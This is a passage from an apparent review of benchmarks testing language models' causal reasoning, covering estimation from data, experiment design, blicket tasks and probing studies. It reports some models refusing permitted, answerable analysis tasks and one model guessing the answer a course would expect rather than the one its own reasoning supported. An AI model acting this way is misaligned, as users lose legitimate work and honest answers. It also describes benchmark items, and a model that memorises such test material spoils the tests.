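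Yang and colleagues also argue that, within limits, an extra variable should not affect the accuracy of a model that has truly learned the method. This standard is too strict, because small errors build up over many steps even when the model uses the right method.

Five checks can help to show what a score means, whichever benchmark it comes from:

1. Audit the answer key. People who know the method should solve a sample of questions without seeing the official answers, and should flag any question with more than one reasonable reading. This tests whether faulty questions explain a low score, or whether a high one rewards agreement with mistakes. Yang and colleagues found poor items in e-CARE, the common-sense test. One asks what followed when a man analysed the composition of the soil, and offers "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it".

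2. Rename the variables. Made-up names should replace familiar ones while the sentences stay grammatical. If the score holds, the model wasn't relying on what it knows about the subject, though it may still recognise the templates. When Shrestha and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 89.1% to 86.9%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64.9% to 53.8%, close to guessing.

3. Remove information that the answer depends on. The altered questions should be mixed with solvable ones, and the model should be free to say that it can't tell. If it abstains on the right questions, it isn't just producing an answer from whatever remains. If the format forces a guess, the tester first needs to work out how well a sensible guesser could do.

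4. Train a simple baseline on questions from the same source. If it fails, that rules out shortcuts based on the features it received, but no others. If it succeeds, the tester can compare a language model's accuracy on the questions the baseline gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues made this comparison for 44 models and found a small advantage on the predictable questions for several companies' models, including those of OpenAI and Meta. They caution that the predictable questions may simply be easier. New questions on which the shortcut and the correct method disagree avoid this problem. The hospital problem would make a good one.

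5. Try an independent test, with different authors and templates. A high score there rules out patterns peculiar to the first test. A low score is informative only if the second test has also passed an audit. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program that generates the questions private, so that models can't learn its patterns in training. Organisers of some competitions between statistical methods for causal inference have already done this.

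## Estimating effects from real or simulated data

The numerical problems so far supplied exact probabilities, but an analyst usually starts with a description of a study and a spreadsheet. The analyst then has to go through the same steps as in the hospital example, or explain why no estimate is possible. A language model working as an agent can attempt all of this because it can open files and run programs it has written.

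Nobody knows the true effect in a real study, so it is hard to grade a model's estimate of it. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented cases. A program draws a causal graph and writes an equation for each variable. A language model then names the variables and writes a story that describes every arrow in the graph. The agent being tested gets the story and a table of data, but not the equations, which determine the right answer.

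In many cases the table omits an important variable, such as the treatment, and gives several noisy measurements of it instead. Some rows, 15% in the mildest version and 4% in the harshest, also include the true values, so the agent can learn how the measurements relate to the variable. Twelve agents took a realistic exam of 100 tasks, with a mix of tasks that roughly follows published research, and a hard exam of 200 tasks with much noisier data. Each agent took both exams three times without internet access.

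### Reading the case

Every model could recover the graph from the story. The realistic exam had 17 tasks of this kind, and 606 of the 612 attempts were perfect. Three of the six misses were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1.

This step is easier in the exam than in practice. The story has to mention every arrow, and a second check sends back any that leave one out. The stories also name the hidden variables. Descriptions of real studies rarely list unmeasured variables, so an analyst has to think of them.

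### The irrigation subsidy

The models differed much more in deciding whether the data could answer the question. In one story, some farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. A farm irrigates only if the subsidy is large enough and its subsoil lets water through. Irrigation increases soil erosion. The subsoil, which no one has measured, also affects erosion directly, so it is a hidden confounder.

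The subsidy is an instrument, which is a variable that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and has no common cause with the outcome. Instruments can get around hidden confounding. Suppose half the farms have permeable subsoil, and these irrigate when the subsidy is large but not when it is small. The other farms never irrigate. If irrigation adds 1 ton of erosion per hectare on permeable soil, then:

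Difference in average erosion between large and small subsidies = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 tons

Difference in the share of farms that irrigate = 0.5

Effect on farms that respond to the subsidy = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 ton

The question was about the average effect over all farms, which these data do not determine. Farms with impermeable subsoil never irrigate, so the records do not show what irrigation would do there. If it would also add 1 ton, the average effect is 1 ton. If it would add 3 tons, the average is 2 tons, but the records would be the same.

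An added assumption can make the ratio equal the average effect. The simplest is that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. If no farm does the opposite of what the subsidy encourages, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the average effect on the farms that respond to the subsidy equals the average over all farms. An analyst can also report the ratio as the average effect on the farms that respond, which requires only that no farm does the opposite.

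GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered in all three attempts that the average effect was not identifiable. GPT-5.5 was right twice and Claude Fable 5.1 once. Seven models answered every time that it was identifiable. Qwen 3.6 checked only that the subsidy was a valid instrument. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear, an assumption not in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the instrument gives only the effect on farms that respond to it, but then guessed that the question came from a course where the expected answer was "identifiable".

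Gemini's reasoning was weaker than its answer. Its argument was that the average effect was not identifiable because the rule for when farms irrigate isn't linear. But if irrigation had the same effect on every farm, the ratio would be correct whatever the rule.

The marking is strict, since researchers often use instruments together with an assumption of constant effects, and the printed question doesn't say whether to allow that assumption. But an analyst who relies on it should say so, because the answer depends on it. Models claimed that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable in 59% of the wrong answers that Leban and colleagues attribute to reasoning. Of these 796 mistakes, 502 came from cases built around an instrument. Most models did far better on another unanswerable structure with a hidden common cause, and ten of the twelve correctly declined at least 92% of those tasks on the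 hard exam. On the instrument cases, scores ranged from 30% to 100%.

### When to decline

The exams mix answerable and unanswerable tasks, so a model can't succeed by always abstaining, as it could on CauGym's questions with missing information. The realistic exam had 16 unanswerable tasks, and abstention was scored on these plus any answerable tasks that a model refused. GPT-6 Astra was right about 96% of the time on this measure, GPT-5.5 73%, and the other ten models between 29% and 60%. Most of these models rarely made mistakes on answerable yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so their main weakness on this exam was giving answers that the data could not support.

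Some models also refused questions that had answers. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 refused about 11 of the 144 answerable tasks in a typical run. These refusals were most common in "front-door" cases, where the confounder is hidden but a measured mediator makes the effect identifiable.

For example, suppose a hidden trait makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the trait affects tar only through smoking. Then nothing confounds smoking and tar, so comparing tar in smokers and non-smokers gives the effect of smoking on tar. Adjusting for smoking removes the confounding between tar and cancer, which gives the effect of tar on cancer. If smoking raises the chance of heavy tar by 0.8, and heavy tar raises the risk of cancer by 0.05 among smokers and non-smokers alike, then smoking raises the risk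 of cancer by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

Models that refused such tasks often identified the hidden common cause but went no further. The average pass rate on the hard exam's front-door tasks was only 41%, but this figure exaggerates the problem. Wrongly refusing to give a number counts as a failure, while any number given is scored separately for numerical error, so a good estimate doesn't raise the pass rate.

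### Designs in published studies

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests similar decisions on real data. Its 174 questions come from 73 research papers, mostly in political science, and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 received each question with the data and a description of the study, and could run Python. It had to name a strategy for identifying the effect, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact kind of effect. It named the right strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got every part right for only 37.9%.

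| Strategy in the answer key | Questions | Median error in the estimate | Strategy right | Every part right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 9.7% | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 21.0% | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 4.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Instrument | 22 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 36.4% |

The remaining question concerned a randomised trial, and GPT-5.3 answered it correctly. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as the age of 70, when dental care becomes cheaper in Japan.

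Some of the low scores are doubtful. For 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model called the effect a "local average treatment effect", while the answer key lists "conditional average treatment effect". Both terms can describe an effect measured only near the cutoff, and many researchers use the first. Accepting it would raise the share of fully correct answers to at most 54%.

Another 24 failures came from one collection of datasets about home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 treated the visits as randomly assigned and adjusted for nothing, but the answer key requires adjusting for 25 background variables. The data are based on a real randomised trial, so the model may have recognised them, but the description it received did not say that the visits were randomly assigned.

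Other mistakes are more directly about causality. Of the 108 incorrect specifications, 42 left out variables the analysis needed, and 22 named the wrong treatment variable. One study estimated how having sisters affects men's views of gender roles, using the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 picked the right treatment and outcome but missed the instrument and adjusted for measured variables instead.

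The final estimates were better than the specifications. In 83% of cases the estimate fell within the 95% interval of the reference analysis, and only two were clearly in the opposite direction. But the reference is another researcher's estimate, not the true effect, and more than one analysis may be defensible. The papers are also public, so some of their results may have been in the model's training data.

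Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, also found that models had more trouble choosing a method for real studies. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for its choices on real studies, compared with 82 on both textbook and simulated data. Four OpenAI models almost always identified the right outcome variable, but they chose the right control variables only about half the time. Models often fell back on ordinary regression. One question asks how education affects earnings, and the reference answer uses living near a college as an instrument. Ordinary regression would instead compare people with more and less schooling, who may also differ in other ways that affect their pay.

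One possible remedy is to make the agent follow a fixed procedure. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to pick a method, then tests the method's assumptions on the data before estimating the effect. These tests can catch some bad choices, but data alone usually can't rule out a hidden confounder.

### What running code repairs

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the same models with and without code in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 questions, each with simulated data that make a well-known mistake easy. One is Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal in the hospital example. Another is selection bias from a collider, as when a study of two diseases includes only hospital patients.

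Models first answered directly from the raw data, with more than 500 rows in each dataset. They then answered again after writing a program to analyse the data. GPT-4o marked the answers against a list of criteria. The scores for the two strongest OpenAI models were:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4.1, no code | GPT-4.1, code | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox and selection bias | 17.3 | 47.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
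| Experiments and effect sizes | 33.6 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Counterfactuals | 6.6 | 12.3 | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Mediators | 53.3 | 49.4 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Working out causal structure | 16.4 | 23.9 | 37.0 | 26.7 |
| Applying results to other groups | 24.3 | 48.6 | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Mean | 25.2 | 37.3 | 40.7 | 43.0 |

Code helped most with Simpson's paradox and selection bias, probably because a program can easily compare recovery rates within age groups, while a model can hardly do so by reading hundreds of rows. Code made o4-mini's answers worse on three of the six topics. It also lowered the scores of some small models, which often wrote programs that failed. Mistral 7B's score fell from 14.4 to 7.7.

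Even with code, the models still had to work out what to calculate. GPT-4.1 with code scored 57.8 on the easiest questions, which name the confounder and ask about Simpson's paradox, and 19.7 on the hardest, which ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome. Marking may explain part of this drop, since a model can lose points for leaving out an explanation that the shorter question didn't request. But Acharya and colleagues also found that code did not improve the choice of method. On real studies, GPT-5-mini scored 60.6 for its choice when asked directly and 49.6 when told to reason by writing a program.

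A suggestive name can also outweigh the data. Du and colleagues gave three models data about a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The drink improved health in some datasets and harmed it in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. All three were right in two of the four combinations of name and effect. These models are old and the test is tiny, so it shows a risk but doesn't measure how often current models make this mistake.

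In CausalDS, where agents could always run code, technical failures made up only about 5% of all failures and rarely recurred when the same agent repeated the task. Choosing a suitable formula wasn't enough either. In front-door cases, leading models used or mentioned the front-door formula in the last program of 67% of their failed numerical analyses and 55% of their successful ones. Many of these failures arose when the agents estimated the effect from noisy measurements and calculated its uncertainty.

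### How far off the estimates are

For a single effect, CausalDS measures error as follows:

Normalized error = |estimate − true effect| / (1 + |true effect|)

The 1 in the denominator keeps the error from becoming enormous when the true effect is close to zero. It also makes large relative mistakes about small effects look minor. An estimate of 0.10 for the hospital's true effect of 0.20 is off by 50%, but its error score is only 0.10 / 1.20 = 0.083. An estimate of 9.1 for a true effect of 10 gets about the same score, though it is off by only 9%.

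The table shows results for six of the twelve models. Answers to "discrete tasks" are either right or wrong, and the right answer may be to abstain. Each model's place is based on an overall score that combines discrete answers, numbers, intervals and graphs.

| | Realistic: discrete tasks passed | Realistic: median error | Realistic: place | Hard: discrete tasks passed | Hard: median error | Hard: place |
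|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 | 1 | 90.4% | 0.155 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 | 2 | 73.0% | 0.121 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 0.149 | 4 | 83.9% | 0.140 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.103 | 5 | 85.4% | 0.125 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 | 11 | 69.0% | 0.437 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 0.267 | 12 | 47.4% | 1.022 | 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's first place on the realistic exam is fairly secure. When Leban and colleagues simulated other exams by resampling the tasks, it beat each of the other models in at least 96% of them. The exam is too small to rank the next six models reliably. Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam also include safety refusals, whereas the hard exam left out cases that had triggered refusals in a trial.

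The median error for the realistic exam covers more than causal effects, because 15 of its 39 numerical tasks are predictions of individual outcomes, which contain unpredictable random variation. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.059 for average treatment effects alone. The hard exam has no prediction tasks.

Noise made the estimates much worse. From the mildest to the harshest noise on the hard exam, median errors rose by a factor of 5 to 15, while the share of discrete tasks passed changed by less than 20 percentage points. Noise in a measured cause usually makes its effect look smaller. In a simple linear case:

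Estimated slope = true slope × variance of the cause / (variance of the cause + variance of the noise)

If the noise has the same variance as the true values, the estimated slope is half the true slope. An analyst can estimate the noise from the rows where the true values are known and correct for it, but a poor correction leaves some of the bias.

One front-door case had a true effect of −0.121 and a noisily measured mediator. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and its answer described the effect as "essentially null". None of the eight leading models produced an interval containing the true effect in any attempt. Their answers correctly treated the effect as identifiable, but the measurement noise had hidden most of it.

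### Intervals that are too narrow

About 95% of 95% intervals should contain the true value. Across both exams, only 39% of the agents' 95% intervals for effects did. The share was 79% when the table gave every variable directly, and 29% with the harshest noise.

Intervals are the main reason GPT-6 Astra came fourth on the hard exam, although it passed the most discrete tasks. CausalDS scores a 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. It then divides by the same denominator as before, so that lower is better. For a true effect of 0.20:

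Interval from 0.14 to 0.26: 0.12 / 1.20 = 0.10

Interval from 0.24 to 0.28: (0.04 + 40 × 0.04) / 1.20 = 1.37

A miss can lose a model up to 10 points in the overall calculation, while a wrong discrete answer loses it at most 1. Someone who cares most about whether an effect can be estimated at all would rank GPT-6 Astra first on both exams. GLM 5.3, which came first on the hard exam, used about 60 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as GPT-6 Astra.

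According to Leban and colleagues, nearly three quarters of the intervals that missed the true value were centred near it but too narrow. Half of these would have contained the true value if they had been 2.7 times as wide. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B would typically have needed intervals six to eight times as wide.

However, their standard for "centred" is generous. It allows an error of up to 0.25, apparently on the normalized scale, since they accept the estimate of −0.017 in the front-door case. The effect there is −0.121, so any estimate between about −0.40 and 0.16 would pass. Some of these misses therefore combine a biased estimate with too much confidence in it. The usual methods for calculating an interval account for how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but not for a correction that is wrong in the same way every time. Leading models used such methods in about 95%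 of their failed numerical analyses, and about as often in their successful ones.

The choice of adjustment method can change an estimate more than sampling variation does. In one case from the realistic exam, nearly everyone with a low value of the confounder received the treatment and nearly no one with a high value did. This left few comparable untreated people at one end and few treated people at the other, so the estimate depended on how the analyst extended the pattern across the gap. The true effect was 0.42. Straight-line or simple curved adjustments gave 0.34 to 0.41, and a more flexible curve gave 0.11. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted about 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three attempts. In CausalDS, whether an effect counts as identifiable depends only on the graph, so an agent that declined to answer because of the gap would have been marked wrong. A very wide interval would have been a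 better answer, but an agent that tries only one adjustment method cannot tell how wide to make it.

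## Choosing experiments to find a cause

In CausalDS, an agent works from a table of data that somebody else collected, but researchers often have to produce the data themselves. They decide which variable to change, in which direction, by how much, and which others to change with it. They also have to remember what earlier tests found and know when to stop.

Experiments can remove confounding, but there may be far too many possible experiments to run. With 25 controls and three settings for each, there are 75 ways to change one control and 2,700 ways to change two.

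### The failing greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on a repair task of this kind. The agent reads that a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has begun to perform badly. It can adjust about 25 controls and run 15 experiments, each on a fresh batch of 400 units, to find the cause and recommend a fix. Some controls act on the hidden cause, while others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and measurement units are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help. On each turn, the agent sees only its latest result and its notes from the previous turn, but it can run code on all the stored data.

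In one greenhouse, a successful investigation would go like this:

1. Measure the greenhouse as it runs. A typical unit yields about 690 grams per square metre per week. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because a hidden difference between planting groups affects all three.
2. Test controls one at a time. Irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day, which leads to a hidden shortage of micronutrients and then to leaf damage. Three other treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause.
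3. Find the dose. The best frequency is 25.6 pulses a day, which raises yield to about 1,040.
4. Explain the fault. Dying leaf tissue is a sign of the hidden cause, canopy temperature and soil moisture are decoys, and more frequent irrigation helps.

The recommended fix must achieve at least 90% of the benefit of the best fix, which a program finds by searching the true model. If yield is the objective here, the agent's fix must bring it to at least 690 + 0.9 × (1,040 − 690) = 1,005.

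The causal account must also score at least 0.8. The score is the average of three marks: one for the sign of the hidden cause, one for the list of decoys, and one for the directions of the controls that act on the cause. An agent that missed one of the two decoys but got the rest right would score (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and pass, while one that got the sign of the cause wrong would score at most 0.67 and fail.

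### Systems with two faults

GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, each passed both in under 4%. Models found working fixes more often than they passed both checks. GPT-6 Astra found one in 53% of cases but sometimes explained it wrongly.

The test includes nine causal structures, each designed to defeat a fix chosen from correlations alone. The table shows how often the recommended fix worked, whatever the explanation:

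| Structure | What the fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause, one way to reach it | Find that control and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Misleading reported outcome | Ignore a control that changes only the reading | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Best dose in the middle | Try doses on both sides | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Confounded chain | Act on the upstream control | 61% | 61% | 53% |
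| Controls that work together | Combine two controls | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Filtered records | Compare interventions instead of records | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Reversed correlation | Move the control against the correlation | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes | Fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subgroup | Treat one subgroup and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT-6 figures come from 18 attempts at each structure, so 6% is a single success. The last two structures both have a second cause to fix. If two causes each account for half the loss, fixing one completely recovers only 50% of the benefit, but the system visibly improves, and an agent may mistake that for success. In three cases, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroup but left out the fix for the other cause. GPT-6 Astra often repaired systems where two controls had to work together, so having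 to use two controls can't fully explain its difficulty here.

### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every experiment as though it were the agent's final recommendation, which shows how far each investigation got. These are results from one run of each model:

| Share of cases | Tested a relevant control alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
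|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls, but often missed a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control alone or in the helpful direction. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they rarely failed to recognise success.

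Poor record-keeping explains some of the failures. When agents could see the whole conversation instead of only their latest notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. Its acceptance rate varied between 22% and 43% in three runs under identical conditions, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15.

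A short program with no language model did almost as well as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. Its fixes worked in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for Astra. The program measured the system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions, and then searched for the best dose of one or two of them. It had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, but it could not explain the faults well and never repaired a system from the last two rows of the structure table. Still, methodical testing was enough to repair about half of these systems, which is more than most models repaired.

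### When the question names the comparison

ACED's other suite specifies what the agent must find out. One part includes questions such as whether one named variable affects another, and nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on it in at least one set-up. A harder part requires complete lists of causes or effects, or a decision such as choosing an action that helps without harming a protected group. In a set-up with separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on this part, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% and GPT-6 Astra 41%.

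This order is nearly the reverse of the repair ranking. The set-up explains part of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra scored 77% when given a single prompt and allowed to run code. Agents also had only four turns, which put models that investigate slowly at a disadvantage. Gemini's results are harder to explain this way. Gemini could usually run a comparison that someone else had specified, but it almost never found a working repair.

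### Machines that need two objects

Psychologists use a "blicket detector" to study how children find causes. This machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. It can follow an "or" rule, where any blicket turns it on, or an "and" rule, where all the blickets must be on it together.

Suppose A and B are the blickets among four objects. Testing each object alone identifies both blickets in four tests under an "or" rule, but under an "and" rule the machine never turns on. For the "and" rule, it is better to test all four objects together, then remove one at a time, putting it back before removing the next. The machine turns off only when A or B is missing, so five tests are enough.

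Early language models did badly at such tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA was largely unable to keep track of the evidence. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let newer models choose their own tests. The models did worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules, although a program that always picked the most informative test solved both kinds every time.

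The researchers then gave the models the results of that program's tests. Every model improved on "and" rules, so choosing poor tests had been part of the problem. DeepSeek's reasoning model became almost perfect, although its own exploration had sometimes been worse than random. GPT-4o explored better than the other models, but even with this ideal data it did worse on "and" rules than on "or" rules, so it also had trouble drawing conclusions from the results. The gap between the two kinds of rules disappeared when a model was made to list possible explanations and eliminate them one by one.

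Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six models with adults who also chose their own tests. The table counts cases where they identified both the blickets and the rule:

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
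| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues defined "top" adults as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. They stress that even strong models generally fell short of this group on "and" rules. When they succeeded on "and" rules, GPT-5 used about 10 tests and adults about 11. Neither was very efficient, since there are only 15 combinations to try.

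### Correct predictions from the wrong graph

An agent can also collect good data and still end with the wrong explanation. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies crystals whose properties follow a hidden structural causal model. It sees some past measurements and changes properties of one crystal, then has to predict the frequency of another and write down the causal graph.

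On systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it combined observations with experiments, its predictions were right 80% of the time and its graphs scored 0.80. The agent can predict the frequency without an accurate graph because it sees all the other properties of the second crystal and nobody intervenes on that crystal. It needs only an equation relating frequency to those properties, and doesn't need to know how they affect one another.

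Agents typically left about half their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs tended to end with an explanation that contradicted data the agent already had. Requiring agents to check their explanations against those data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables. Allowing more experiments helped only modestly, so careless checking seems to have hurt accuracy more than the limit on experiments did.

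### Drones that came back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent misleading evidence. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can test 200 drones in up to ten deployments before submitting a final design, but it sees damage only on the drones that survive. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna helps enemies detect the drone, so many survivors have broken antennas. Protecting the antenna therefore makes the drone easier to detect, even though the damage on the survivors makes it look sensible.

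The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 52% for random designs and 78–85% for the best possible designs. When the researchers removed the selection bias from the data, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the bias misled them. Language models acting as judges gave credit for causal reasoning in just 5–7% of sessions, though they agreed only moderately on those marks.

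The remaining gap is partly statistical. The best designs are calculated from the true model, which no agent sees. If an agent runs ten equal deployments, each has 20 drones, and in a deployment of that size a design with a true survival rate of 60% will show 70% or more about a quarter of the time. This noise could explain why some agents found a weak antenna setting that worked and then abandoned it. The researchers also criticise agents for trying no more than two values of at least one part, which happened in 74% of the sessions they examined. But trying three values of every part, one part at a time, would take 15 deployments.

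A software leak revealed the scenario's name to some of the agents. In trials where an agent repeated the name in its report, survival was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than in trials after the researchers fixed the leak. The agents could evidently act on a hint about the hidden mechanism, even though they had failed to work out the mechanism themselves.

### Causal mistakes and other mistakes

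Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues say they can't tell failures of causal reasoning from failures of statistics or search by recording where repairs stop. Some cases are fairly clear. An agent that trusts a confounded correlation and moves a control the wrong way has made a causal mistake, while one that finds the right control but not its best dose has a search problem. An agent that overlooks a second cause may have either problem, since it might not have considered one or might have run out of experiments.

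*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these more directly. Agents had to buy data to find which variables, all with meaningless names, directly caused an outcome. A variable that acts only through a mediator isn't a direct cause, and an experiment that holds the mediator fixed can rule it out. When given experiments that held the other variables fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With experiments that let the other variables change, it did so in only nine. It had probably mistaken some indirect effects for direct ones, which is a causal error.

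Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors in their main test to the design of experiments, but that figure leaves out the observational data that agents had bought. When the researchers analysed those data themselves, they could correct most of the errors. If agents are credited with that analysis, the share of errors due to missing or weak evidence falls to 31%. Every variable in this test is visible, so adjusting for the right ones can replace an experiment. Many agents already had the data they needed but didn't adjust for those variables.

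Three models held other variables fixed in their experiments only when given a written procedure. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra held other variables fixed without the procedure and was right every time.

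## Evidence from inside the models and from their written reasoning

Benchmark scores don't show how a model reached its answers, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the model's internal computations and in the reasoning it writes before it answers.

### Probes and activation interventions

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, based on the text up to that point.

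A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. For example, we could give a model thousands of case notes from the hospital, record its activations, and train a probe on half of them to tell severe cases from mild ones. If the probe classifies the other half correctly, the activations contain information about severity.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Descriptions of symptoms will leave traces in the activations even if the model recommends the same treatment for everyone. Researchers can test use more directly by changing the activations to represent a mild case, leaving the text alone, and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's hierarchy to these methods. Under that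 hierarchy, a probe finds an association, while changing the activations to control the output measures the effect of an intervention. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that research on models' internals tends to produce false positives.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found a clear case of this in arithmetic. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. In base 7, 500 is 1313, so the digit in position 1 (counting from zero on the right) is 1. The textbook method is to divide 500 by 7, round 71.4 down to 71, then divide 71 by 7 and take the remainder. The transformers got 99.83% of new problems right, and probes could read the intermediate results from their activations almost perfectly.

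The probes had found the textbook method's intermediate results at the place where the model reads the requested position. Darade and Thorat tested what passes from there to the answer by replacing it with the activations from another problem. If the other problem had a different number or base, the answer never changed. If it asked for a different position, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore carried the requested position and not the intermediate results. Probes could also read much of the same information before the network was trained, so the probe results don't establish that the transformers used the textbook method. They may still do something like it later, at the point where they produce the answer, which the study did not fully analyse.

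### Small transformers trained on invented systems

Probes are easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what produced the training text. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use such a setting to test whether a language model represents the hidden variables of the structural causal model that generated its data.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer on text about 59,049 systems, each with four variables and linear equations. Some strings reported measurements from a named system, often after an intervention, and others answered counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included only measurements. The transformer still answered counterfactual questions about them with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. It must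 have combined what it learned about each system with a method it learned from the other systems.

The researchers also trained probes to read the weights in each system's equations, which could be −1, 0 or 1. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 50% for one weight to 100% for another, compared with 33% for guessing. The transformer's answers were almost perfect, so it probably had all the weights in some form, and a weak probe result therefore doesn't show that information is missing. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe read a weight of 1 instead of 0, the transformer's answers became correct for the altered system. The short version of the paper shows one example of this, at a layer where the probe identified that weight only 40% of the time, so the transformer's success on new systems is stronger evidence.

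This result is evidence against Pearl's 2018 argument. It doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training text reported the results of interventions. The setting was also unusually favorable to the model, since every string named the system it described. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude only that prediction may be enough for causal models to emerge.

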